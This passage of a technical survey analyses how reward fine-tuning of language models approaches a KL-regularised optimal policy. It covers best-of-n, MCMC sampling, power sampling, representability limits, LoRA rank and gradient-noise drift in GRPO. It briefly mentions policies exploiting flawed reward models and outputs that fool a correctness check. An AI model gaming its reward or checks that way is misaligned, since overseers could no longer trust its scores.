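| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |

None of the six reached its target, even on tasks this small. On toxic stories, PPO came closest in reverse KL, the direction it optimises, but DPG and contrastive twist learning did better in forward KL. This pattern is consistent with a policy that gives too little probability to some of the outputs the optimum produces. On infilling, PPO was further from the target than DPG in both directions, so the choice of reverse KL doesn't fully explain its distance there. But DPG had the advantage of learning from exact samples of the target, whereas PPO learned only from its own outputs. On reviews, PPO's results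 varied so much, with an uncertainty of 0.31 on the reverse KL, that its ranking means little.

The need for exact samples from π* limits the method. For the first two tasks, the researchers could get exact samples by drawing from the reference and accepting each output with the probability the classifier gave it. In a stricter version of the toxicity task, one exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Exact sampling would be far harder for a billion-parameter model at β = 0.01. Without exact samples, only the lower bound on log Z is available, and using it underestimates the reverse KL.

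### Best-of-n as a cheap stand-in

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. Yang and colleagues tried to explain why it often matches or beats reinforcement learning on reward per nat of KL. Their proof assumes that the model samples each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. If the KL budget is Δ and n = exp(Δ), then as outputs grow longer, best-of-n achieves asymptotically the same reward as the optimum with that budget, and the two distributions converge.

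Real text has memory, since each token depends on those before it. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend the result to Markov sources, in which the next token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. For outputs of m tokens and a budget of δ nats per token, they prove that

KL(best-of-n‖π*) / m → 0 as m → ∞, with n = exp(mδ)

This guarantee has three limits. The KL per token goes to zero, but the total KL could still grow, for example with the square root of the length. The required number of samples, n, also grows exponentially with the length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token response needs e^50 samples, or about 5 × 10^21. Finally, the guarantee requires the reward to be a sum of local terms, whereas a reward model or an answer check scores the whole response.

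For a single choice with no ties in reward, Balasundaram and Rameshwar work out when best-of-n matches the optimum exactly. Best-of-n multiplies an output's reference probability by a factor proportional to F^(n−1), where F is the share of reference outputs that score no higher. The optimum multiplies it by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). The two agree only if F rises exponentially with the reward up to a maximum score, and there is no particular reason to expect this of a reward model's scores.

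When rewards are pass-or-fail and ties are broken at random, best-of-n samples exactly from π* at some β. In the running example, best-of-4 succeeds 87% of the time and keeps a and b at 3:1, as π* does at β ≈ 0.43. On a prompt where the reference succeeds 1% of the time, best-of-4 matches π* at β ≈ 0.71. So for automatically checked answers, best-of-n gives exact samples from π* on each prompt, but the matching β varies between prompts.

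### Sampling the optimum with a Markov chain

QAlign, which Faria and Smith (2025) introduce in *Sample, Don't Search*, samples from π* at a chosen β without training anything. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that make a long series of small random changes whose results eventually follow the target distribution. Starting from a response y, the algorithm picks a random position, lets the reference model rewrite everything from there on, and accepts the new response y′ with probability

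min( 1, exp( (r(y′) − r(y))/β ) × length(y)/length(y′) )

Otherwise it keeps y. In either case, it then repeats the step. Z cancels because the rule uses only a ratio of two probabilities under π*. The reference probabilities also cancel, because proposals are sampled from the reference model. In the running example at β = 0.5, the chain always accepts a move from c to a, and accepts a move from a to c 13.5% of the time.

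Faria and Smith applied QAlign to an eight-billion-parameter model from the open Tülu 3 family, before its preference training. They compared it with the version that the Tülu 3 developers had trained further by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They generated 1,024 responses per question from each and chose the final answer by majority vote or, for open-ended tasks, by taking the response most similar to the others.

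| Benchmark | QAlign | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA (misleading questions) | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 67.1 | 65.6 |

The DPO model scored slightly higher than QAlign on three of the five benchmarks, and most of QAlign's lead in the average came from TruthfulQA. The average is therefore weak evidence that QAlign reached the optimum and the DPO model missed it.

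Sampler error could also be large. Each new response keeps the opening of the previous one, so 1,024 steps give far fewer than 1,024 independent samples. Weighted majority voting, which reweights ordinary reference samples by exp(r/β), has the same limit as QAlign at the same β. It averaged only 59.2, eight points below QAlign, so at least one of them had not converged.

The reward model certainly made errors, since best-of-n with the same reward model averaged 53.5, well below the 62.3 of a plain majority vote that ignored the reward. In a separate test on school mathematics, best-of-n first improved with more samples and then got worse, while QAlign kept improving. Faria and Smith attribute this to QAlign's fixed target, since best-of-n behaves like the optimum for a smaller and smaller β as n grows. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives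 an effective β of about 0.62 for n = 16 and 0.32 for n = 1,024. Slow convergence may also have helped QAlign, because a chain that is still close to the reference exploits the reward model less.

When the reward is flawed, higher accuracy is not evidence that a policy is closer to π*. Faria and Smith also chose β so that the chain would accept about half its proposals, rather than matching it to the DPO model's penalty or KL. The experiment therefore supports QAlign as a way to get better answers from a given model, but it does not measure how far the DPO model is from its own optimum.

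### Power sampling, a target with an exactly known reward

One way to remove the reward model from the problem is to use the reference's own log probability as the reward. Setting r(y) = log π_ref(y) in the formula for π* gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α, where α = 1 + 1/β

so α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this the power distribution and propose it as a substitute for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

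The power distribution differs from low-temperature sampling, which raises each next-token probability to the power α separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single continuation with a total probability of 0.45, and another leads to two continuations with 0.275 each. At α = 2, low-temperature sampling weights the openings by 0.45² and 0.55², so the second is more likely. The power distribution weights them by 0.45² and 0.275² + 0.275², so the first is more likely, and it leads to the most likely complete text.

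Karan and Du sample from the power distribution with a Markov chain like QAlign's, working through the text in blocks of 192 tokens with ten rewriting steps per block. Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 69.0% for low temperature alone and 78.5% for GRPO. On HumanEval, which consists of programming problems outside GRPO's training domain, power sampling scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%. Power sampling also beat GRPO on pass@k for every k above 1. Karan and Du caution that such chains can need exponentially many steps to converge. Accuracy levelled off after about ten steps per block, but this does not establish that the chain had converged.

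Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that these samplers never get near the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. When they ran the Markov chain for 400 steps at high α, it behaved like a search that accepts a proposal only if it is more probable than the current output. They also ran Power-SMC, a sequential Monte Carlo version, with 64 parallel outputs at α = 4. Only about eight outputs still had appreciable weight after 64 tokens, and the final outputs had just six distinct beginnings among them.

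They then trained a model to match the target directly. Their method, Power-RLOO, uses the RLOO algorithm to minimise the reverse KL to the power distribution. Training starts from low-temperature sampling, so the network has to learn only the correction for future tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent at α = 4. In this comparison, best-of-n picks the output with the highest average log probability per token, and the resampling version keeps the four most probable of 16 partial outputs every 64 tokens.

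| Model and benchmark | Low temperature | Power-SMC | Best-of-n | Best-of-n with resampling | Power-RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 63.1 | 70.6 | 67.2 | 70.0 | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 31.4 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 29.7 | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | 35.1 | 35.8 | 36.5 | 32.6 | 41.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 43.6 |
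| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 29.4 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 26.5 | 29.2 |

Power-RLOO came first on both benchmarks for one model and on neither for the other two. Its largest lead is on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, where a six-point difference is about twelve of the 198 questions. Talwar and colleagues conclude that earlier gains came from picking probable outputs rather than from approximating the power distribution. The mathematics results support this for Power-SMC, since simply selecting probable outputs nearly matched it, but the accuracy comparison leaves out Karan and Du's own sampler.

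Even here, the absolute distance is unknown. The training loss equals the reverse KL to the target minus log Z. Because log Z is unknown, a falling loss shows that the policy is getting closer to the target, but not how far away it still is. There is only indirect evidence that Power-RLOO is more faithful to the target than Power-SMC. As α rose, Power-RLOO's samples became more probable under the reference, as they should, whereas the probability of Power-SMC's samples hardly changed.

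Power-RLOO's collapse to extremely short outputs on the base Qwen model looks like an effect of the objective. Suppose a short reply has a reference probability of e^−10 and each full solution has one of e^−50. At α = 4, the short reply has a weight of e^−40 and each solution has a weight of e^−200. Probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, so there are at most e^50 such solutions, and their total weight is at most e^−150. The optimal policy therefore almost always gives the short reply. Power-SMC and best-of-n avoided this outcome because they stayed far from the optimum, and they scored better on this model as a result.

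## Can a finite network represent the optimum?

A language model writes one token at a time, so to sample from π* it needs the optimum's probabilities for each next token. They follow from a sum over whole responses. Take every response that begins with a given prefix and add up the weights π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). The total is the prefix's probability under the reference times the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's continuations of it. The *prefix value* puts that average on the scale of the reward:

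V(prefix) = β log E_ref[ exp(r/β) | prefix ]

Dividing the total for the prefix plus one token by the total for the prefix alone gives

π*(token | prefix) = π_ref(token | prefix) × exp( (V(prefix + token) − V(prefix))/β )

For a finished response, V is the reward, and for an empty prefix, it is β log Z, the best attainable score. For the prefixes in between, the network has to adjust each token's probability to account for everything that might follow it.

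Suppose the reference is equally likely to start with opening X or opening Y. X always earns a reward of 0.5, while Y earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, so their expected rewards are equal. At β = 0.1, V is 0.5 for X and about 0.93 for Y, and the optimum chooses Y 98.7% of the time. V approaches the expected reward as the penalty becomes very strong, and the best reward still reachable as the penalty weakens. The second limit is in line with the remark in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) that the underlying equation turns into an ordinary maximum.

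A network that learned only expected rewards would therefore approximate a different target. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) train a separate scorer to predict the expected reward of a partial response and use it to reweight a frozen model's next-token probabilities. They prove that this rule is optimal for an objective that treats each token separately, and they note that this objective is more restrictive than the one over whole responses. Their rule would leave X and Y equally likely.

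### Why the prefix value can be intractable

Consider a prompt that contains a logical formula with 100 true-or-false variables. The reference writes 100 random bits, and the reward is 1 if they make the formula true and 0 if not. Checking an answer is easy, but the prefix value depends on the share s of continuations that satisfy the formula:

exp(V/β) = 1 + (exp(1/β) − 1) s

Knowing V exactly thus amounts to counting solutions, and no known algorithm does that efficiently for every formula. Here, this makes π* a hard target only when the penalty is weak, meaning β is small. If the formula has one solution, the optimal policy finds it practically every time at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1, it finds the solution with a probability of only about 10^-26, so a policy that guesses uniformly at random is already almost optimal.

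*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result with a similar construction. The target distribution is over strings consisting of a formula followed by a satisfying assignment. Scoring a complete string is fast, but the probability of the first bit after the formula can reveal whether the formula has a solution. For example, we can extend a formula by adding a new first variable and requiring that either this variable is false or the original formula holds. The extended formula always has a solution, but the first bit can be "true" only if the original formula has one.

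Deciding whether such formulas have solutions is NP-complete. Most complexity theorists believe that networks of polynomial size cannot solve NP-complete problems. If they are right, the number of parameters needed to match this target grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the string, and more data or longer training doesn't help. Lin and colleagues also prove that approximating the next-token probabilities to within a constant factor is hard. A lookup table with an entry for every prefix would work, but its size grows exponentially.

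The problem remains even when the reward is simple. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) consider the requirement that a text have an exact length. In their proof, the model writes a random assignment of truth values to a formula's variables, then stops if the assignment satisfies the formula and writes one more token if it doesn't. The probability of the shorter length equals the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, so computing it is as hard as counting them. The difficulty comes from the reference model, since checking the length is trivial. The probability is easy to compute if a fixed opening determines whether the text meets the requirement. It is also easy for requirements such as an exact length if the model's predictions depend only on a bounded summary of the preceding text.

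These are worst-case results about growing string length, so they don't establish that an 8-billion-parameter model is too small for 1,000-token answers to mathematics problems. Where the reference often succeeds, a few dozen sampled continuations per candidate token would estimate V quite well. V is hard to estimate when success is rare and β is low enough for the rare successes to dominate.

Writing out reasoning before an answer may help. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues point out in *Thinking into the Future* (2026) that a standard model spends one pass through the network on every token, however difficult the token is. Reasoning tokens allow more computation before the model answers. But if the complexity conjecture holds, reasoning of polynomial length still cannot solve every formula. In the usual objective, the reasoning is part of the response, so its tokens need prefix values too.

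### What the correspondence with energy-based models settles

An *energy-based model* gives each complete sequence a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The ideal optimum π* has this form, with score log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove that every such model over sequences of bounded length corresponds to exactly one token-by-token model. The conversion is the prefix-value recursion, which works backwards from the end of the text and adds to each token's immediate score the value of everything that can follow it. Generating text from left to right therefore does not in itself prevent a model from representing π*.

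The theorem is compatible with the hardness results because it allows a separate number for every combination of prefix and next token. The time needed to convert a token-by-token model into an energy-based one grows linearly with the length of the text, but the time needed for the reverse conversion grows exponentially.

For networks that compute these numbers approximately, Blondel and colleagues bound the damage:

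KL(π‖π*) ≤ 2T × (largest error in any logit)

where T is the maximum length. An error of 0.01 over 1,000 tokens allows a divergence of up to 20 nats. The bound is pessimistic, because it takes the worst error over all prefixes, including those that the policy never writes. But β matters here too, since an error in V becomes an error in the logit after division by β. At β = 0.001, misjudging a prefix's value by 0.001 shifts the logit by a full unit.

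Blondel and colleagues also show that Transformers, the standard architecture of language models, can make the largest error as small as desired. The result requires the width of the network's internal vectors to grow with the vocabulary. It does not establish that a Transformer of practical size is enough, or that gradient training would find the right weights. Their experiments confirm the correspondence on tiny models that learn from example texts, where exact computation is possible. The experiments do not show how much harder the next-token scores are to learn than the reward itself.

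### How a restricted policy drops a mode

A policy that must choose two bits independently illustrates what can happen when π* lies outside the set of distributions that a model can represent. If the reference is uniform over the four pairs, the reward is 1 for matching bits, and β ≈ 0.26, then π* gives probability 0.49 to each of 00 and 11, and 0.01 to each of 01 and 10.

| Policy | 00 | 11 | 01 and 10, each | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
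|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | infinite |
| Each bit is 0 with probability 0.976 | 0.953 | 0.0006 | 0.023 | 0.67 | 2.96 |
| Each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.27 | 0.60 |

The penalised objective ranks policies by reverse KL, so a policy that almost always writes 00 scores better than an even split. A policy that almost always writes 11 scores equally well. The best policy in this restricted family therefore almost never writes one of the two good outputs, although the target gives both the same probability. Further training within the family would not recover the missing output. Under forward KL, the even split scores better. It keeps both good outputs but writes a wrong one half the time.

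Losing one output counts here as an effect of training, because π* keeps both. GX-Chen and colleagues traced reverse KL's reputation for settling on one peak to this situation. An ordinary language model does not have this particular restriction, because it can choose the first bit evenly and then copy it with probability 0.98. The example would therefore apply to a real network only if the network were restricted in some other way.

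### Where a language model's limits come from

One source of restriction is that all prompts share the same weights. Suppose two prompts each have the answers "yes" and "no", which the reference gives equally often. "Yes" earns 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, while "no" earns the opposite. If the network could only shift the probability of "yes" by the same amount on both, the average reward would stay at 0.5 whatever it did, and the KL penalty would make no shift the best choice. At β = 0.5 the separate optima would say "yes" 88% and 12% of the time, and the shared policy's gap would be about 0.22. Large networks can distinguish far more prompts than this. (Sharing has a benefit as well, since it lets training affect outputs that it never sampled.)

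The output layer imposes another limit. As *Thinking into the Future* describes, the network condenses the preceding text into a vector of D numbers, and a fixed matrix turns that vector into one logit per token in the vocabulary. With D = 4,096 and 150,000 tokens, the logits can vary in only 4,096 independent directions. In the extreme case of D = 1, with three tokens whose output weights are −1, 0 and 1, a hidden value z gives logits of −z, 0 and z, so the middle token can never be the single most likely one. The optimum may require a pattern of prefix values that the matrix cannot produce. In practice, only a few tokens are plausible at most positions, which should make the limit less severe.

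Many developers impose a further limit to save memory. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. The width of the thin matrices, called the rank r, caps the number of independent directions in which training can change the weight matrix.

### Adapter rank under reinforcement learning

If capacity were the main obstacle, a higher adapter rank should help. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) used GRPO to train adapters of eight ranks on the open model Qwen 3 8B. Each run made one pass through the same 5,399 hard mathematics problems, and only the rank differed.

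| Adapter rank | Trainable parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 million | 79.3% |
| 4 | 10.9 million | 79.3% |
| 8 | 22 million | 78.1% |
| 16 | 43.6 million | 76.2% |
| 32 | 87.2 million | 77.3% |
| 64 | 174 million | 73.1% |
| 128 | 348 million | 4.7% |
| 256 | 696 million | 2.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | about 8 billion | 77.3% |

The small differences in the table mean little, since full fine-tuning averaged 73.2% over three random seeds with a spread of 7.6 points. The collapse at high rank is far too large to be variation between seeds. Lack of capacity cannot explain it either, because a rank-256 adapter can represent every update that a rank-1 adapter can. The optimiser must have failed to find solutions that the adapter could represent.

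Larger batches reduced accuracy. At rank 64, it fell from 73.1% to 8.7% when the batch doubled from 64 to 128 responses, and a second seed gave nearly the same result. Larger batches also meant fewer updates, because every run made a single pass through the data. The collapsed adapters did not use their extra capacity. By one measure, the rank-256 adapter's update was effectively spread over about 18 directions.

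The threshold is not a general property of LoRA. Kazakov and Javat did not tune the learning rate for each rank, and they note that earlier work with the same base model found no collapse at rank 128. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) mixes a reward with imitation of a teacher model. In its experiments on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the mean reward stayed between 0.824 and 0.844 as the rank rose from 8 to 128.

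Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that even low-rank adapters match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. The lab, an AI company, had expected this because a pass-or-fail reward carries at most about one bit of information per response. In Kazakov and Javat's runs, with eight responses to each problem, the correctness check supplied at most about 43,000 bits. An adapter with 2.7 million parameters has ample room for that. But this argument is about what the network can learn from training. Specifying π* exactly could take far more information than a training run delivers.

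Model size is harder to study than adapter rank because a larger model is a different reference policy, with a different optimum. A higher score from a larger model may just reflect a better starting point. Parameter count alone doesn't determine the score. On the same problems, the best adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B reached 3.9% and 3.5%, compared with 84.0% for Qwen 3 8B. Kazakov and Javat suggest that the amount of pre-training may explain the difference, but the models also differ in architecture and training data.

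None of this evidence shows that capacity is the binding limit in large models, and the rank experiments suggest that optimisation limits accuracy instead. They are much weaker evidence about the distance from π*. Kazakov and Javat trained without a KL penalty, so a policy that always gave the same correct answer to each problem would have been optimal. A rank-1 adapter might reach full accuracy and still be unable to preserve the reference's ratios among correct answers. Equal accuracy also need not mean equal solutions. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. A direct test would train adapters of several ranks at the same positive β, on a task small enough to estimate log Z, and check whether the smallest gap achievable with careful tuning shrinks as the rank rises.

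## What does the noise of sampled gradients do to a policy?

A network that could represent π* exactly might still miss it, because training follows gradients estimated from a few samples. An estimate is unbiased if its average over all possible batches equals the true gradient. With fixed training data, the errors of different batches tend to cancel. In reward fine-tuning, the policy generates its own data, so a batch that happens to contain too many copies of one answer makes that answer more probable, and the next batch is likely to contain even more.

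### Drift between equally good outputs

Suppose a policy has only two outputs, a and b, with equal rewards, and p is the probability of a. Each step draws one output and moves p a fraction η of the way towards it:

p → p + η(1 − p), with probability p

p → p − ηp, with probability 1 − p

The average change is ηp(1 − p) − η(1 − p)p = 0, so the step favours neither output. But the change has a variance of η²p(1 − p), which gradually removes variety. The product p(1 − p) is half the chance that two independent samples differ, and its expected value after one step is

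(1 − η²) p(1 − p)

At η = 0.1, about 37% of the original value remains on average after 100 steps and 5% after 300. In the long run every policy settles on one output. Since the mean of p never changes, a policy that starts at p = 0.75 ends up writing only a in three runs out of four and only b in the rest, so the 3:1 ratio holds only as an average over runs.

Population geneticists call this neutral drift. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, derive it for language models, with noise that shrinks as 1/√B for a batch of B samples. In the two-output model, averaging B samples per step cuts the loss of variety from η² to η²/B. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) makes the same comparison with genetics for GRPO's groups of samples. According to Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, GRPO preserves the ratios among correct answers on average but does nothing to restore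 them after a random shift. Natural gradient ascent does preserve the ratios on average, but ordinary gradient steps favour the likelier of two tied answers, so both the noise and this feedback change the ratios.

Drift could also explain any of GX-Chen and colleagues' random-integer runs that settled on 2. Noise can make a run settle on either answer, even though both the optimum and the feedback favour 1.

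### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty pulls p back towards its value under the optimum, which for tied rewards is its value under the reference. If each step also closes a fraction κ of that distance, p(1 − p) no longer decays to zero. Its long-run average, as a share of its value at the optimum, is

(2κ − κ²) / (2κ − κ² + η²) ≈ 2β / (2β + η)

The approximation uses κ ≈ ηβ, which holds near the optimum. At η = 0.1, the policy keeps about 91% of the variety at β = 0.5, 67% at β = 0.1 and 2% at β = 0.001.

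With the penalty, the policy thus fluctuates around π* instead of permanently losing variety. Smaller steps then preserve more variety indefinitely, rather than only delaying its loss as they do without a penalty. The calculation assumes that the penalty's pull is exact, but real training has to estimate the penalty from samples too.

### From two outputs to a neural network

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, extend the argument to neural networks. They begin with a case in which every sampled output earns a reward of 1 and the algorithm subtracts no baseline. The model then repeatedly imitates its own samples. The true gradient is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one and training cannot raise them all. The parameters θ therefore form a *martingale*, a random process whose expected next value is its current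 value:

E[θ_(k+1) | history] = θ_k

The output probabilities have the same property, apart from an error of order η².

Huang and colleagues then expand the entropy H around the current parameters. The first-order term averages to zero, which leaves the curvature. If the entropy is concave (curves downwards) along every segment that an update could follow, with curvature of at least μ, then

E[H after the step] ≤ H before − (μη²/2m) Tr F

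Here m is the number of samples, and Tr F is the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the log probabilities respond to changes in the parameters. Zero-mean noise can therefore lower the expected entropy at every step.

The concavity condition cannot hold everywhere. Entropy is never negative, and a function that is concave over an unbounded parameter space and bounded below must be constant, which entropy is not. For a softmax policy with two outputs, let p be the probability of the first output and z be its logit minus the other's. The second derivative of the entropy with respect to z is p(1 − p)(z(2p − 1) − 1), which is negative only when p lies between about 0.176 and 0.824. Outside that range, small zero-mean noise in z raises the expected entropy. The simple drift model avoids this problem because its noise has a mean of zero in p, not in the logits. Many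 next-token choices are more lopsided than 82 to 18, so the theorem does not establish that noise will drive a language model to a single answer.

It predicts that expected entropy should fall even if every sample earns −1, as long as the concavity condition holds, because the average gradient is still zero. This is counterintuitive because training then penalizes the likeliest outputs most often, which would seem to spread the distribution out. In the two-output model at p = 0.8 and η = 0.1, the reversed step lowers p to 0.78 in four cases out of five and raises it to 0.88 in the fifth. The average of p(1 − p), which measures variety, falls from 0.160 to 0.158 because the large decrease in the fifth case outweighs the small increases in the other four.

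Huang and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on GSM8K with a reward of −1 for every response. Entropy tended to rise, with occasional steep falls. But they used only one random seed, and a single run is weak evidence about an average over runs.

Huang and colleagues also trained with real rewards and compared runs with and without advantage estimation. The runs that used it lost less entropy and eventually reached similar training rewards. SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, gave a similar result. They attribute the smaller entropy loss to the gradient's lower variance, but subtracting a baseline changes more than the variance.

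### Baselines and early commitment

A baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) separated its effect on variance from its other effects. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, minimized at some value b*, so the baselines b* + ε and b* − ε produce equal variance. They compared the two on a task with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, using natural gradient steps and a starting policy that chose the best action less than 1% of the time. With ε = 0.5, all 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action. With the lower baseline, policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on the action worth 0.7. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline b* also settled on that action.

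The sign of the advantage explains the difference. When the baseline is low, almost every action has a positive advantage, so training reinforces almost any action the policy samples. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline gives most actions a negative advantage, which makes the policy less likely to repeat them and keeps its entropy higher for longer. Chung and colleagues prove that in one three-action problem the minimum-variance baseline can lead the policy to the wrong action, while a higher-variance baseline set between the best and second-best rewards always leads it to the right one.

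Noise can therefore reduce reward as well as variety. In a problem with two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1, the share of 100 runs that ended on the action with reward 0 rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size increased. Chung and colleagues saw similar effects in a maze of four rooms, where the agent could not reach any goal with the lowest baseline.

The ablation by Huang and colleagues cannot separate the effects of lower variance and weaker commitment, because their advantage estimators change both. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that subtracting the policy's average reward from each sampled reward lets sampled natural gradient training converge to the best action. It also cites earlier evidence that weaker commitment may matter more than lower variance.

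Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, measure how quickly a policy commits to an action when training draws that action at every step. The *committal rate* is the largest power α for which the combined probability of all other actions shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α after t steps. The chance that training never draws another action is the product of the repeated action's probabilities over all steps. If the other actions have a combined probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, the product after T steps is 1/(T + 1), which goes to zero, so training will eventually draw one of them. If their combined probability is 2^(−t), the product levels off at about 0.29, so about 29% of runs never try another action.

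Ordinary softmax gradient ascent has a committal rate of 1, while the natural gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate. Mei and colleagues prove that a rate above 1 for any inferior action leaves a positive chance of never reaching the best action. This reverses the ranking under exact gradients, where the natural gradient converges exponentially fast and the ordinary gradient only at a rate of 1/t. The natural gradient also kept the tied answers a and b at 3:1 when the gradient was exact, but with sampled gradients it can settle permanently on any single answer.

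Smaller steps or a better baseline can reduce this risk, but Mei and colleagues show that an algorithm that isn't given the best action in advance can generally either be certain to reach it, at a rate no better than 1/t, or converge faster with some chance of failure. Their theory covers a short list of actions with one best choice, positive rewards observed without noise and no KL penalty. It supports the claim that sampling can reverse the ranking of optimisers more than it supports any estimate of how often a large model will fail.

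### Group size

If the outputs in a GRPO group all succeed or all fail, each reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. If each output succeeds with probability p, this happens in a group of G outputs with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Success probability | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
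| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0% |

With a group-average baseline, a group of sampled answers produces no gradient if all of them fail or all of them succeed. When all fail, the computation spent on the group is wasted. When all succeed, the group also provides no new information about how to succeed, but the lack of an update preserves variety among correct answers. The change in the logit difference between two correct answers is proportional to the difference in their counts times the share of failures in the group. Drift among correct answers therefore slows as accuracy rises and stops when every answer is correct.

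Without a baseline, an all-correct group still pushes the policy towards whichever answers happened to be sampled. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyses a related case where the reward is agreement with the majority of three samples. Unanimous groups account for all of the policy's average movement under REINFORCE without a baseline, but contribute nothing to the update under GRPO.

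How large should a group be? *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates how much of the gradient of a very large group a smaller one delivers on average. Falling short by no more than a fraction ε requires approximately

G = 1 / (8ε p(1 − p))

For a shortfall of 5%, that gives 10 outputs at a success probability of 50%, 28 at 10% and about 250 at 1%. The formula underestimates the number needed at very high or very low success probabilities. Using a single group size for all prompts therefore produces too many outputs for prompts of medium difficulty and too few for very hard or very easy ones.

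Larger groups reduce the variance of each update, but they can also make an update more likely to reinforce a common correct answer without having sampled a rare one. Suppose a policy outputs a correct answer a with probability 0.09, another correct answer b with probability 0.01, and a wrong answer c with probability 0.90. The update reinforces a without having sampled b if the group contains both a and c but not b. The chance of this is 49% with 8 outputs, 69% with 32 and 28% with 128. A group of 8 often contains no correct answer, while a group of 32 usually contains a but not b.

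*F-GRPO* (2026) tested a variant of GRPO meant to preserve rare correct solutions. For each of 97 prompts, it tracked the five correct solutions least likely under the base model. With eight samples per group, on 89 prompts the variant left more total probability on these five solutions than ordinary GRPO did. On 77 prompts, it gave them a larger share of the probability assigned to a fixed pool of correct solutions. Ordinary GRPO therefore loses some rare solutions that a different weighting can keep, but this comparison doesn't show that noise is the cause.

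### Separating lost variety from higher accuracy

A fall in entropy does not always mean that a policy has lost good answers. With pass-or-fail rewards, Huang and colleagues split the entropy into three parts:

H = h(ρ) + ρH⁺ + (1 − ρ)H⁻

Here ρ is the accuracy, h(ρ) is the entropy of the pass-or-fail outcome (at most 0.69 nats), and H⁺ and H⁻ are the entropies within the correct and incorrect outputs. In the experiments, H⁻ was usually several times H⁺. Suppose H⁺ is 50 nats and H⁻ is 200. Raising accuracy from 40% to 80% then lowers the total entropy from about 141 to 81 nats, even if the correct answers keep their relative proportions. This drop also occurs at the ideal optimum, so the objective causes it. Noise can further reduce diversity among the correct answers, and that reduction appears in H⁺.

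Their *conditional KL* penalty targets that loss. It measures the divergence between the policy and the reference after restricting both to correct outputs. For each correct sample, the algorithm computes the log ratio of its probability under the policy to that under the reference, subtracts the average log ratio of the correct samples in the group, and penalises the remainder. Incorrect samples receive no penalty.

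The conditional penalty changes the objective as well as the training. In the running example, the new optimal policy has probabilities 0.75, 0.25 and 0 at every positive β. With the ordinary penalty at β = 1, the optimal policy would be correct only 64% of the time. A developer can therefore make the conditional penalty strong enough to resist drift without losing accuracy. The conditional penalty doesn't remove reward exploitation, because an output that fools the check counts as correct.

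Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH problems with GRPO and each penalty in turn. A strong ordinary penalty severely limited the gain in reward. The conditional penalty allowed higher reward while preserving the entropy of correct answers. Over 20 passes through the data, a conditional penalty of strength 1 preserved that entropy about as well as an ordinary penalty of strength 0.3, and its accuracy was consistently higher.

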